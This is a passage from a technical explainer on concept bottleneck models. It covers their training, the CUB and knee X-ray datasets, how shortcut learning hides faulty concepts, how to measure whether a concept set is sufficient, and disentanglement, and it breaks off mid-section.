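# Finding and fixing faulty concepts in concept bottleneck models

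## How concept bottleneck models work and how a faulty concept escapes notice

A concept bottleneck model is a neural network that predicts in two steps. It first scores a fixed list of concepts, which are properties a person can name, such as "red wing" or "bone spur", and then computes the label from those scores. The layer that holds the scores is the bottleneck, because everything the network uses from the input has to pass through it. These models suit settings where someone must answer for the prediction. For example, a radiologist can see which findings on a knee X-ray led to a grade of severe arthritis, overwrite a wrong finding, and watch the grade change.

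In 2009, face and animal recognition systems predicted attributes first and then identities, but networks that predicted labels directly from pixels soon became more accurate. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen et al., 2020) revived the approach with modern networks and gave it its current name. *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann et al., 2026) surveys more than 100 works on such models, over 80 percent of which deal only with images.

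### The two parts and the scores between them

The concept encoder is a function $g$ that takes an input $x$, such as an X-ray, and returns $k$ concept scores. The label predictor is a function $f$ that takes those scores and returns the label, so the model computes $\hat{y} = f(g(x))$. Concept accuracy measures how well $g(x)$ matches the true concept values, and label accuracy measures how well $f(g(x))$ matches the true label. To turn an ordinary network into a concept bottleneck model, Koh and colleagues resize one layer to $k$ units and add a training term that trains each unit to match its concept. People have to supply concept labels only for training.

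For a yes-or-no concept, the encoder first produces an unbounded number, called the logit, and a sigmoid function maps it to a soft score between 0 and 1. A score of 0.83 for "red wing" is read as an 83 percent probability that the wing is red. Rounding the score to present or absent gives a hard score. Most of the models that Knab and colleagues survey use soft scores, which are easier to train and can represent uncertainty. However, the difference between 0.83 and 0.91 can also hold information unrelated to wings. This is called leakage, and many researchers consider it a defect, though some consider it partly useful.

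Newer models let even more information pass from the encoder to the label predictor. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) uses a general definition in which the encoder gives each concept a vector of $m$ numbers, and a separate scoring function turns that vector into the one score a person reads. The label predictor uses the vectors. When $m = 1$ and the representation is the score itself, this is the simple model. With larger $m$, the label predictor's input is no longer the same as what the person reads.

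### Three ways of training

The training data are triples: an input, its true concept values and its true label. Koh and colleagues compare three ways of using them.

In independent training, the encoder learns to predict concepts from inputs, and the label predictor separately learns to predict labels from the *true* concept values. At test time the label predictor receives predicted scores, which it has never seen before. Sequential training removes that mismatch. The encoder comes first, and the label predictor then learns from the encoder's own scores, mistakes included. Joint training fits both parts at once by minimising a single sum over the training examples $i$ and concepts $j$:

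$$\sum_i \Big[\, L_Y\big(f(g(x^{(i)})),\, y^{(i)}\big) \;+\; \lambda \sum_j L_{C_j}\big(g_j(x^{(i)}),\, c_j^{(i)}\big) \Big]$$

Here $L_Y$ is the penalty for a wrong label, $L_{C_j}$ is the penalty for a wrong value of concept $j$, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of concept errors relative to label errors. As $\lambda$ goes to zero, the model becomes an ordinary network trained only on the labels, and as $\lambda$ goes to infinity, it approaches the sequential model. Koh and colleagues chose $\lambda = 1$ for knee X-rays and 0.01 for bird photographs. The table gives their test errors. For X-rays, these are root mean square errors, in grade points for the label (on a scale from 0 to 3) and in standard deviations for the concepts. For birds, they are the share of wrong answers.

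| Training | X-ray label error | Bird label error | X-ray concept error | Bird concept error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 0.240 | 0.529 | 0.034 |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 0.243 | 0.527 | 0.034 |
| Joint | 0.418 | 0.199 | 0.543 | 0.031 |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 0.175 | – | – |

On X-rays, the bottleneck adds no label error. On birds, it adds over six points under independent or sequential training, but joint training removes most of that increase. Joint training can do this because the label penalty also affects the encoder, changing what the concept scores respond to. Yet the joint model has the lowest concept error of the three on birds, so this change can't be detected from concept accuracy.

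Knab and colleagues describe the choice of training method as a trade-off. Joint training lets the two parts of the model adapt to each other but makes leakage more likely. Sequential training reduces leakage, but a person who later corrects a concept score may not know what values the encoder normally produces. Independent training is the usual recommendation when leakage and corrections matter most, but it needs concept labels for both parts.

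### Reading an explanation

Bontempelli, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2022), in *Toward a Unified Framework for Debugging Concept-based Models*, write the usual form of the second step as a weighted sum. The score of class $y$ is

$$s_y(x) = \sum_j w_j^{(y)}(x)\, c_j(x)$$

where $c_j(x)$ is the score of concept $j$ and $w_j^{(y)}(x)$ its weight for that class. The class with the highest sum gets the highest probability. The explanation of a prediction is then the list of pairs $(w_j^{(y)}(x), c_j(x))$, one for each concept.

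A concept's contribution to a prediction is its score multiplied by its weight, so a concept adds little if either is near zero. For example, a score of 0.95 for "red wing" shows that the encoder found a red wing, but the wing has no effect on the result if its weight is zero. When the label predictor is a single linear layer, as in Koh and colleagues' bird model, anyone can read the weights directly. Their X-ray model uses a three-layer network instead, so each concept's weight changes from one image to the next, and an analyst has to estimate it afterwards, for example from gradients.

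Bontempelli and colleagues call these explanations faithful because the input affects the class score only through the pairs. This is an advantage over a heat map laid on a finished network, which may misdescribe what the network computes. But the guarantee applies to the numbers, not to the concept names. Nothing in the formula ties the third entry of the list to actual bone spurs. It has that name because somebody chose it and training pushed the entry towards the matching labels.

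### Three families of models

The models in this literature differ mainly in where their concepts come from. *Concept-based Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Poeta, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes several types of concept, each with its own kind of model, including symbolic concepts that people define, prototypes taken from training samples, and textual concepts taken from descriptions of the classes.

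The original kind of concept bottleneck model is trained on concept labels. People choose the concepts and annotate the training inputs with them. This annotation is expensive, but concept accuracy can't be measured without it.

A part-prototype network is an image classifier that finds its own concepts. Each class has a few prototypes, which are points in the network's internal feature space that stand for patches of training images. Training moves a class's prototypes so that they respond strongly to parts of that class's images and weakly to parts of other images. For a new image, the network measures how closely any part of it resembles each prototype and adds up the resemblances with fixed weights. A person inspects a concept by looking at its prototype's patches. The concepts aren't named beforehand, so there is no concept accuracy to report. In an example from Bontempelli and colleagues,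 a patch shows a yellow square, and the user has to work out whether the prototype responds to the yellow, the square or both.

In the third family, a language model writes the concepts and a vision-language model scores them. The usual scorer is CLIP, a network trained to match images with their captions. It turns the image and a phrase such as "a bird with bright feathers" into two vectors, and the concept score is the cosine of the angle between them. Many recent models use this method because it needs no concept annotation. Knab and colleagues caution that this may only replace one demanding assumption with another, because the scores now depend on how well the pretrained model captures the phrase's meaning.

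### Two datasets and three measures

Most experiments on faulty concepts use one of two image collections. CUB (Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011) holds 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. For each image, one crowdworker who was not a bird expert marked 312 attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape, as present or absent and noted whether the relevant part was visible. Because these marks were noisy, Koh and colleagues replaced them with a majority vote for each species. For example, if more than half of the crows were marked as having black wings, they gave every crow that label. They then kept only the attributes present in at least ten species, which left 112 concepts.

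After that clean-up, all photographs of a species share one list of concept values, including values for parts that a given photograph does not show. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* that a network could recognise the species in some other way, look up its list, and score 100 percent on concepts without checking any of them in the photograph. They found that the species-level labels match the original marks on only about 82 percent of image-concept pairs. Classifiers given the original marks named the right species at most 37.5 percent of the time. This is not a strict upper limit, because the marks contain errors, but many published models exceed 70 percent.

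The Osteoarthritis Initiative (OAI) dataset contains knee X-rays from people who have osteoarthritis or are at high risk of it. Koh and colleagues used 36,369 observations of 4,172 patients, where each observation is one knee at one visit. The label is a severity grade on a four-step scale. The ten concepts are bone spurs and bone hardening, each graded at four places around the joint, and joint-space narrowing on the inner and outer sides. Radiologists graded each knee separately, so two knees with the same severity can have different concept values. Nobody graded spurs or hardening for participants who never reached a threshold grade in either knee, and the dataset as used records those findings as absent.

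Tests of these models often use entropy and mutual information. Entropy, $H(Y) = -\sum_y p(y)\log_2 p(y)$, is the uncertainty about a quantity before one observes anything, measured in bits. It is about 7.6 bits for 200 equally common species and at most 1 bit for a yes-or-no concept. Mutual information, $I(C;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid C)$, is how much knowing $C$ lowers the uncertainty about $Y$, and it is zero when the two are unrelated.

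AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. AUC is useful alongside accuracy when a concept is rare. On CUB, absent values outnumber present ones by about nine to one on average, according to Koh and colleagues' figures, so a model that always answered "absent" would be about 90 percent accurate but have an AUC of 0.5. In Saralajew and colleagues' audit, a jointly trained model that learned from the original per-image marks had a concept accuracy of 80 percent but an AUC of only 0.64.

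### The hidden fault

Teso, Stammer and colleagues (2022) wrote in their survey *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* that imperfections in learned concepts can damage both a model's predictive power and the meaning of its explanations "while being hard to spot". They called for methods of concept-level debugging, which find and correct faults in the concepts or in how the model weighs them. A standard test set contains nothing designed to expose such a fault, and an invented example shows how completely such a fault can escape notice.

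Suppose a model calls a knee X-ray "severe" when a weighted sum of two hard scores exceeds 1.5. "Bone spurs" has a weight of 2 and "joint-space narrowing" a weight of 1, so spurs alone are enough for a "severe" label but narrowing alone is not. Assume that this rule is medically correct and that the narrowing score is always right. The bone-spurs score is faulty because the encoder has learned to detect a small mark that one scanner at the home hospital prints in the corner of its films. Staff send most patients with suspected spurs to that scanner.

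The home hospital tests the model on 1,000 new X-rays. The mark appears on 294 of the 300 X-rays with spurs and on 14 of the 700 without. The "spurs" score is therefore right on 980 X-rays, a concept accuracy of 98 percent. Label accuracy is also 98 percent, since spurs determine the label under this rule. The score's AUC for spurs is 0.98, so AUC does not reveal the fault either. A test for leakage about the label would also miss it, because Espinosa Zarlenga defines such leakage as a representation having more information about the label than the true concept has, and here the true concept already determines the label.

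The explanation is still false, even for the patients on whom it looks best. For one of the 294 patients with spurs and the mark but no narrowing, the pairs are (2, 1) for spurs and (1, 0) for narrowing, which reads as "severe, because of bone spurs". A radiologist who checks the film will find the spurs and agree. But covering the mark without altering the bone lowers the sum from 2 to 0 and flips the verdict, while retouching the spurs out of the film and leaving the mark changes nothing. Teso and colleagues observe that explanations often expose a model that relies on a watermark, but this model's explanation lists the watermark as "bone spurs".

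A second hospital has the same mix of patients but no such scanner. The "spurs" score there is 0 for everybody, so the sum never passes 1 and the model misses all 300 severe cases. Its accuracy is still 70 percent because the other 700 patients are not severe. At a third hospital, where that scanner takes every film, the model classifies all 1,000 patients as severe. Concept accuracy drops to 70 percent at the second hospital and 30 percent at the third, but staff can see this only if they grade bone spurs by hand, which the model was supposed to make unnecessary.

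Koh and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that a model that has learned a spurious correlation can still show high concept accuracy when the validation set is skewed. Concept labels do not prevent the model from learning such a correlation, because they specify what the encoder should output but not which part of the image it should use. In an example from Knab and colleagues, the encoder may predict "outdoors" by detecting grass.

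Scanner marks like these are a realistic problem, and an example of what researchers call shortcut learning. *There Are No Shortcuts to Anywhere Worth Going* describes a case similar to the invented one, in which a network depends on a text label added to the image and its test results are misleadingly high as long as the labels are present. The best-documented example involves ordinary networks without concepts. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) studied 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. For the two larger systems, a network correctly identified the source of over 99.9 percent of images. Pneumonia appeared on 34.2 percent of the images from one of these systems and 1.2 percent from the other, so sorting patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861.

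A pneumonia network trained on both systems scored 0.931 on new images from those two and 0.815 at the third. The third had only 39 positive cases, so the true figure there could plausibly be anywhere from 0.745 to 0.885. A follow-up experiment by Zech and colleagues strengthens the shortcut explanation. They drew training groups that differed only in how pneumonia was divided between the two systems. Compared with an even split, a tenfold difference in rates improved results on those two systems but not at the third.

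The OAI knee X-rays also contain cues of this kind. Dartmouth Health describes a study in which networks used these images to predict whether patients avoided beer or refried beans. The predictions were surprisingly accurate but had no medical basis.

There is some evidence that a bottleneck protects against shortcuts. Koh and colleagues cut the birds out of the CUB photographs and pasted them onto new scenes, so that each species always appeared in its own type of place in training, and then shuffled the places for the test. An ordinary network got the species wrong 62.7 percent of the time, while the three kinds of bottleneck model got it wrong between 48.2 and 49.6 percent of the time. Koh and colleagues attribute the difference to many species sharing each concept, so that the encoder is trained on "black wing" against many backgrounds and is less likely to learn the background instead.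 This protection depends on the artefact being more closely correlated with the label than with any one concept. In the scanner case the artefact is correlated with the concept itself, so the protection is lost. Even among the birds it was only partial, and the errors were hard to detect from concept accuracy, because models that got about half the species wrong still got about 93 percent of their concept values right.

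## Choosing concepts that are sufficient for the task

In the invented X-ray example, the concepts were the right ones, and the fault was in how the encoder detected one of them. But even if an encoder detects every concept perfectly, the concepts together may not be enough to determine the label. That depends on the list of concepts, which the builder chooses before training. Teso and colleagues note that it is often unclear which concepts are relevant, and they think a first list will probably be too short.

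### Four requirements for a concept set

Bontempelli and colleagues call a set of concepts high-quality for a decision if it meets four requirements:

1. The concepts are sufficient to determine the true label.
2. They are approximately independent of one another.
3. Each concept is meaningful.
4. Each concept is easy to interpret, for instance because it is simple.

The task requires sufficiency because a label predictor that receives only concepts cannot generalise well if they don't contain enough information to determine the label. The other three requirements, simplicity, independence and meaning, concern communication with people. Concepts can meet one requirement without meeting another. For example, a subtle statistic of feather texture might reliably separate two species, yet no birdwatcher could use it. A builder can check sufficiency and simplicity before building the encoder,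 but independence and meaning depend heavily on what the encoder learns.

### Where the concepts come from

Experts can supply the concepts they already use, such as a radiologist's list of findings. Their colleagues can understand these concepts, which are usually relevant to the label. However, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring What Matters* that annotating a dataset with $m$ concepts multiplies the annotation cost by $m$. Using expert vocabulary also doesn't guarantee clean labels. The same paper reviews the ten datasets that appear most often in 123 papers on concept bottleneck models, and finds at least one fault in each. Eight of the ten contain subjective concepts, including all three collections of skin lesions, and five have missing annotations.

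Crowdworkers cost less than experts, so a builder can afford to label more concepts and images. But they can mark only what a non-expert can see, and their errors are hard to trace when only one person marks each image. CUB's labels for 312 bird attributes have both problems.

A language model can write hundreds of concepts from the class names alone, and a vision-language model can then score them on every image. This source offers the widest coverage for the least work, and its concepts are readable phrases, but both steps can go wrong. Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) note in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* that invalid concepts can survive filtering. Some are irrelevant to the task or describe things no image could show, yet still influence predictions.

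Their experiments tested the scoring step separately. They gave three models of this type the concept lists that people had used to annotate three datasets, so any difference came from the vision-language model's concept labels, not the choice of words. On some tasks those labels differed considerably from the human ones, even when experts had written the concept descriptions. The models could also classify images correctly from poor concepts, and classification accuracy was only weakly related to concept quality. In one example, a model wrongly detects a necktie in a celebrity's photograph and uses it to classify the person correctly as male. Espinosa Zarlenga adds that this source needs concepts that people can put into words and a pretrained model that covers the field, which rules out many specialised tasks.

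The remaining option is to discover concepts in the data. Part-prototype networks do this with image patches. Another method trains a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites another network's internal values as a combination of a few active features. It then gives each feature the closest-matching name. Concepts discovered in the data are certain to correspond to something in the images. But they are named only after they are found, so the builder cannot ask for a particular concept, and some may have no good name. Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, also note that concepts drawn from visual content leave out context and abstract relations.

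A builder who lacks concept labels can borrow them from another dataset, but the resulting concepts may depend on which dataset is used. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) explained one scene classifier with labels from two image collections. For each of 32 concepts, they located the direction in the classifier's feature space that best matched each collection's labels. The directions from the two collections were nearly unrelated, with an average cosine similarity of 0.078, although each direction recognised its concept well within its own collection. The researchers suspect that differences between the collections are responsible. For example, dogs appear in 12 percent of the images in one and 0.5 percent in the other. The experiment concerned explanations of an already trained network, but an encoder trained on borrowed labels could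 also depend on the dataset they came from.

### A comparison where the true rule is known

On real data, nobody knows which concepts determine the label, so it is hard to compare these sources fairly. Skirzyński and colleagues avoided this problem by creating a synthetic task. They used images of two types of cartoon robots and wrote a rule that sets the probability of each type from the robot's body parts. They trained standard concept bottleneck models on five concept sets and an ordinary network on the images alone.

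| Concept set | Label accuracy |
|---|---|
| The 7 concepts in the true rule | 84.5% |
| 12 concepts that annotators would list from a sample of robots | 77.6% |
| The same 12, labelled by CLIP | 71.9% |
| 12 concepts chosen by a language model | 72.7% |
| 12 single words ranked by CLIP | 74.2% |
| No concepts (ordinary network) | 88% |

The three automated sets used a different training method from the other two, so CLIP's labels may not be the only cause of the drop from 77.6 to 71.9 percent. The drop from 84.5 to 77.6 percent is easier to explain. The rule depends on whether a robot's feet are pointy or flat, and there are five pointy shapes and five flat ones. The training sample contained only six of these ten shapes, so the simulated annotators listed six foot concepts, one per shape. In the test set, 40 percent of robots had one of the other four shapes. For these robots, all six foot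 concepts are correctly "absent", so the model cannot tell whether the feet are pointy or flat.

Better detection cannot make up for an insufficient set of concepts. When Skirzyński and colleagues replaced every score for the annotators' concepts with its true value, the model was right on 92 percent of robots with familiar feet but only 77 percent of those with unfamiliar feet. With the concepts from the true rule, the figures were 93 and 91 percent. The annotators' list was longer and more detailed, but it covered fewer foot shapes, because the true rule's single concept "pointy feet" also applies to shapes that nobody has seen before.

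### How many concepts people can use

A longer list of concepts is more likely to be sufficient but is harder to read. Ramaswamy and colleagues measured the difficulty with 125 people recruited online. Most participants saw photographs of scenes with a list of 8, 16 or 32 concepts. They marked which concepts were present and then tried to pick which of four classes the model had predicted.

Participants spotted 71.7 percent of the concepts present in an image when given a list of 8, but only 56.8 percent when given 32. Their median time per image rose from 17.4 to 46.2 seconds. The extra concepts did not help them predict the model's output. The concepts they marked indicated the class the model had predicted about 64 percent of the time, regardless of the list's length. A separate group, which saw example images for each class instead of concepts, identified the predicted class 60 percent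 of the time. Results varied so much between participants that this difference is only weak evidence that the concepts helped.

Participants also chose between shorter explanations and ones that matched the model more often. About 82 percent preferred 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and only 6 percent preferred 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues therefore recommend fewer than 32 concepts per explanation. Their participants had little machine learning experience, and the researchers acknowledge that a developer debugging a model might accept more complexity.

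Models for CUB usually use 112 concepts, far more than that limit. Real bird attributes overlap too much for eight yes-or-no concepts to distinguish the 200 species, even though eight such concepts have 256 possible combinations. But the limit applies only to what a person reads for one prediction, so the full vocabulary can be longer. Many models are trained with a penalty that pushes most of the label predictor's weights to zero, so that each class depends on only a few concepts.

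### How hard the concepts are to learn

An explanation such as "bathroom, because of a toilet and a shower" suggests that the network first recognises the objects and then infers the room. That order is doubtful if the room is easier to recognise than the objects. Ramaswamy and colleagues compared the two using average precision, which measures how well a classifier ranks positive cases above negative ones. They adjusted the scores so that those for rare and common concepts were comparable. For CUB, the median score was 2.3 percent for concepts and 65.9 percent for species. For a large collection of everyday objects and scenes, it was 7.6 percent for concepts and 37.5 percent for scenes. Bathrooms scored 43.3 percent, higher than any of the five concepts that best explained them, which ranged from 39.9 percent for toilets to 9.6 percent for screen doors.

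The size of the gap is partly due to the test. Each concept classifier was a single linear layer on top of a network trained on other images, and a network trained on the concepts themselves would probably do better. Still, the direction of the result matters when choosing concepts, because the easier a species is to learn relative to its beak shape, the more an encoder gains by inferring the beak shape from the species. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using only concepts that are easier to learn than the classes. They regard this as necessary for a correct explanation, though it does not guarantee one.

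### Measuring sufficiency

A concept set is sufficient when the true concept values determine the label, i.e. $H(Y \mid C) = 0$. The table shows an insufficient set of two concepts for four equally common bird species.

| Species | Red wing | Curved beak | Chance of naming it correctly | Remaining uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | present | present | 100% | 0 bits |
| B | present | absent | 100% | 0 bits |
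| C | absent | absent | 50% | 1 bit |
| D | absent | absent | 50% | 1 bit |

Without the concepts, the uncertainty about the species is $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits. The concepts identify A and B but leave an even choice between C and D, so the average remaining uncertainty is $H(Y \mid C) = \tfrac12 \cdot 0 + \tfrac12 \cdot 1 = 0.5$ bits, and the best possible accuracy is 75 percent. A better encoder or more training photographs cannot raise that maximum as long as the label predictor receives only the true concept values, but a third concept on which C and D differ can. A concept such as "pale wing" that is the opposite of "red wing" would add no information, even though it would be strongly related to the species.

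Sometimes the input does not determine the label either, and then it is unfair to blame the concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga therefore defines completeness by a different quantity, which should be close to zero:

$$I(Y; X \mid C) = H(Y \mid C) - H(Y \mid X, C)$$

This is the information about the label that is in the input $X$ but not in the concepts. If every photograph shows clearly whether a bird is C or D, then $H(Y \mid X, C) = 0$ and the concepts are missing 0.5 bits. If C and D look identical and differ only in their song, $H(Y \mid X, C)$ is also 0.5 bits, so the concepts are missing nothing that a photograph could provide, although accuracy is still limited to 75 percent. Similarly, when the true label is ill-defined, Bontempelli and colleagues replace it with the best prediction that anyone could make from the input.

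Bontempelli and colleagues' first requirement, sufficiency, applies to one decision at a time, which they argue is what matters when somebody examines a single explanation. The two concepts in the table are sufficient for a bird of species A, even though the set as a whole is incomplete. Someone building a model doesn't know which birds it will have to classify, so they need a complete set, meaning one that is sufficient for all of them.

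Espinosa Zarlenga argues that incomplete concept sets are normal in practice, because annotation is expensive and nobody can foresee every concept that a future task will need. Missing concepts can greatly reduce accuracy. On a version of CUB with only 22 concepts, an independently trained model classified 47.6 percent of birds correctly, while a model with 500 extra unnamed units reached 73.3 percent. Results like this are one reason to let some additional information through the bottleneck.

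### The completeness score

Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, turned the same idea into a score based on accuracy:

$$\eta = \frac{a_C - a_r}{a_f - a_r}$$

Here $a_C$ is the best accuracy achievable from the concept scores, $a_r$ is the accuracy of random guessing, and $a_f$ is the accuracy of the network whose behaviour the concepts are supposed to explain. A score of 1 means the concept scores are enough to match the network's accuracy, and 0 means they are no better than guessing. To apply the score to a dataset without a network, Yeh and colleagues replace the network's prediction with the true label, which makes $a_f$ equal to 1. The four-species set then scores $(0.75 - 0.25)/(1 - 0.25)$, or about 0.67.

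Yeh and colleagues give an example in which each of $m$ concepts is present or absent with equal probability, independently of the others, and the label is 1 when an odd number are present. All $m$ concepts together determine the label and score 1. If any one is missing, the rest predict the label no better than chance and score 0. Each concept is also useless by itself, so a builder who screened candidates one at a time for correlation with the label would reject all $m$.

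Information in a model's soft concept scores can make a meaningless set of concepts look complete. Tapli and colleagues trained models whose "concepts" were random strings of letters or words from Roman law, and these models still classified photographs from 100 categories with over 85 percent accuracy. This happened because the concept encoder and the label predictor were both linear. Two linear steps in a row are equivalent to one, so the model could classify images as if the concept layer were not there. When Tapli and colleagues added a non-linear step to the encoder, the irrelevant concepts lowered accuracy by about 25 percentage points. A builder who wants to know whether the concepts themselves are sufficient should therefore calculate the completeness score from their true values.

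True values are not available for concepts that a language model has just written, but Tapli and colleagues offer a check that uses only a vision-language model. They score each image against every concept, standardise the scores, keep the 100 highest and convert them into a probability distribution. The distribution's entropy is low when a few concepts stand out, and close to its maximum of 4.61 (using natural logarithms) when none does. On the 100-category photographs, entropy averaged 3.66 for concepts written for those categories and 4.50 for Roman-law terms.

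On CUB the same comparison gave 4.31 for the human-chosen bird attributes and 4.49 for Roman law, a much smaller difference. Tapli and colleagues caution that no single threshold works for every vision-language model. The check also measures relevance, not sufficiency. If "plain brown wing" stood out on both species C and species D, the entropy would be low, but the model still couldn't tell them apart.

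### What CUB's labels can support

Whether CUB's 112 concepts are sufficient depends on which labels count as the true values. According to Saralajew and colleagues, the majority vote used by Koh and colleagues gives each species a unique list of concept labels. With these class-level labels, $H(Y \mid C)$ is zero and the set is sufficient. But this results from the vote, and the photographs may not show enough of the concepts to identify the bird.

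These labels match the original marks on only about 82 percent of image-concept pairs, and workers' uncertainty is not the main reason. When Saralajew and colleagues counted only the marks that workers were certain about, they lost almost half of the pairs, and agreement rose to just 84 percent.

Their audit identifies three causes of the mismatch. Some parts are hidden, as when a photograph does not show the bird's legs. The vote removes differences within a species, such as those between males and females. Workers also make mistakes, such as describing the tail in a photograph that shows only the head. In about 65 percent of the disagreements, the worker marked the concept as present but the class-level label records it as absent. Hidden parts cannot explain these cases, so voting and workers' errors must account for most of the mismatch.

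An encoder that reported exactly what the crowdworkers saw would thus score about 82 percent on the class-level labels. Koh and colleagues' models score about 97 percent. Saralajew and colleagues conclude that scores so far above 82 percent require predicting what is typical of the species, including features the photograph doesn't show. That probably explains much of the difference, but a careful observer would make fewer mistakes than the crowdworkers and might agree with the class-level labels more than 82 percent of the time.

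Accuracy is much lower without the vote. Saralajew and colleagues' best classifier, a small neural network, identified 37.5 percent of birds correctly from the workers' marks, where guessing would give 0.5 percent. By Yeh and colleagues' formula, this is a completeness of about 0.37. Logistic regression and boosted decision trees did only slightly worse, which suggests that the marks limit accuracy more than the choice of classifier does. Using only the marks that workers were certain about made the results considerably worse, because it discarded so much information.

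Saralajew and colleagues treat the 37 percent as the centre of a reference band. A model could legitimately exceed it for reasons besides errors in the marks. A yes-or-no mark omits differences of degree, such as how curved a beak is, which a model can use. The standard training split also has only 4,796 photographs, or about 24 per species, and a classifier with more examples might get more out of the same marks. An accuracy of 45 percent is therefore no cause for suspicion. If accuracy is over 70 percent, the builder should find out where the extra accuracy comes from, since it may not come from the named concepts.

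### Checking a concept set before training

These findings suggest a procedure that a builder can follow before training the full model:

1. Label individual inputs by hand, with at least two people marking each one, and include several examples of every class. Do not give all members of a class the same values, because the set will then look sufficient whatever the inputs show. Reword or drop concepts on which the annotators often disagree or which the inputs rarely show.

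2. Estimate the accuracy that the true concept values allow. With a short list, group the inputs that share the same values and count how often the most common label in each group is correct. With a long list, almost every input may have its own combination, so this count would misleadingly approach 100 percent. In that case, train several simple classifiers on the true values and test them on new inputs.

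3. Compare the result with the accuracy of an ordinary network trained on the raw inputs. If the network is much better, the inputs hold information that the concepts lack. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (2022) recommends labelling additional concepts when completeness is low. The most useful candidates are those that separate labels the current set confuses, like species C and D. Try them in combination as well as singly, because of cases like the odd-number rule.

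4. Repeat the estimate on inputs from a group that played no part in choosing the concepts, such as another hospital's patients. In the robot experiment, this step would have revealed the missing foot concept.

5. If a vision-language model is to supply the labels, compare its scores with the hand-made labels from the first step, one concept at a time. Use AUC for rare concepts.

6. Train a simple classifier for each concept and compare it with one for the label, using the same features for both. A concept that is much harder to learn than the label needs clearer annotation or a simpler replacement.

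7. Count how many concepts a person would have to read for one prediction, and shorten the list if there are more than about 30. Removing a concept can make two labels indistinguishable again, so repeat the accuracy estimate after each cut.

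## Keeping concepts separate and true to their names

A concept set can pass all of these checks and still give misleading explanations, because the checks mostly use true concept values, while a trained model uses learned scores. Readers of an explanation made of scores and weights assume that each score stands for one concept. Suppose a "red wing" score is the sum of 0.8 for a red wing and 0.2 for a curved beak. Rounded to 0 or 1, the score correctly shows whether each bird has a red wing. If the label predictor gives "red wing" a weight of 10 and "curved beak" a weight of 0, the explanation implies that the beak has no effect, but a curved beak adds 2 points to the class score.

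Concepts are disentangled when the model represents each one separately, so that a concept's score reveals nothing about another concept beyond what its true value would reveal. Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, require each learned concept to match a single true concept, allowing for a reversible change of values such as swapping "present" and "absent". The "red wing" score is not disentangled, because it also reveals the beak's shape. Scores of 0.2 and 1 mean the beak is curved, and scores of 0 and 0.8 mean it is straight.

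### Zero correlation is not enough

One way to separate scores is to train them to be uncorrelated. But correlation only measures how well a straight line relates two quantities. Let $X$ be $-1$, $0$ or $1$ with equal probability. Its covariance with its own square is

$$E[X \cdot X^2] - E[X]\,E[X^2] = 0 - 0 \cdot \tfrac{2}{3} = 0$$

so the correlation is also zero. Yet $X$ completely determines $X^2$. The two share 0.92 bits of mutual information, which is all the uncertainty there is about $X^2$.

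Chen, Bei and Rudin introduced concept whitening in 2020. It uses a layer that makes the network's internal dimensions uncorrelated, then rotates them so that example images of each concept score highest on that concept's dimension. Any spare dimensions are also uncorrelated but aren't assigned a concept.

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, tested concept whitening on images of the handwritten digits 1 to 6. The task was to predict whether the digit is less than 4, which depends on three concepts: "is 1", "is 2" and "is 3". The researchers aligned one dimension with "is 1" and another with "is 2", and left the spare dimensions to pick up "is 3". In most training runs, the model learned only one of the two aligned concepts well, so they analysed a run in which both had an AUC above 0.9. The model from this run also passed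 the other checks that the method's inventors had used, including reduced correlation between dimensions.

Mahinpei and colleagues then trained a separate network to predict each concept from a single dimension. It could predict any of the three concepts from any dimension, named or spare, with over 95 percent accuracy. Always answering "no" would be right only about 83 percent of the time, since each digit makes up about a sixth of the images.

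They give two reasons. First, uncorrelated dimensions can still depend on each other, as $X$ and $X^2$ do. Second, each dimension is a map of many values across the image. Later layers receive the whole map, but the standard checks reduce it to one number. The label predictor's weights were also misleading, at 0.874 for the "is 1" dimension and 0.056 for the "is 2" dimension, although the two concepts matter equally. It is less clear how much of the hidden information affected the label, because the final layer used only the average of each map.

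Concept labels do not guarantee separation either. Mahinpei and colleagues jointly trained a concept bottleneck model on three concepts that were independent by construction, with labels for all of them. The model's score for each concept predicted that concept almost perfectly, but it also predicted the other two with AUCs of 0.63 to 0.67. A score with no information about the other concepts would have an AUC of 0.5.

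### Measuring dependence when real concepts are correlated

The concepts in these experiments were independent, so any dependence a model showed between them was clearly a fault, but real concepts are rarely independent. Heidemann, Monnet and Roscher (2023) found in *Concept Correlation and Its Effects on Concept-Based Models* that CUB's most strongly correlated pairs include a blue forehead with a blue crown. Among German traffic signs, an octagonal shape goes with the word "stop". An encoder whose forehead and crown scores were independent would have to be wrong about many birds.

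Correlations between concepts can also be useful. *Improving ARDS Diagnosis Through Context-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) reports that correcting medical concepts while accounting for their correlations fixed more wrong diagnoses than treating each concept independently. Full independence is therefore the wrong target, and Bontempelli and colleagues' requirement of approximate independence is hard to apply literally. Later measures instead test whether the learned scores depend on each other more than the true values do.

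Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, first scale the mutual information of two quantities $a$ and $b$ by their entropies:

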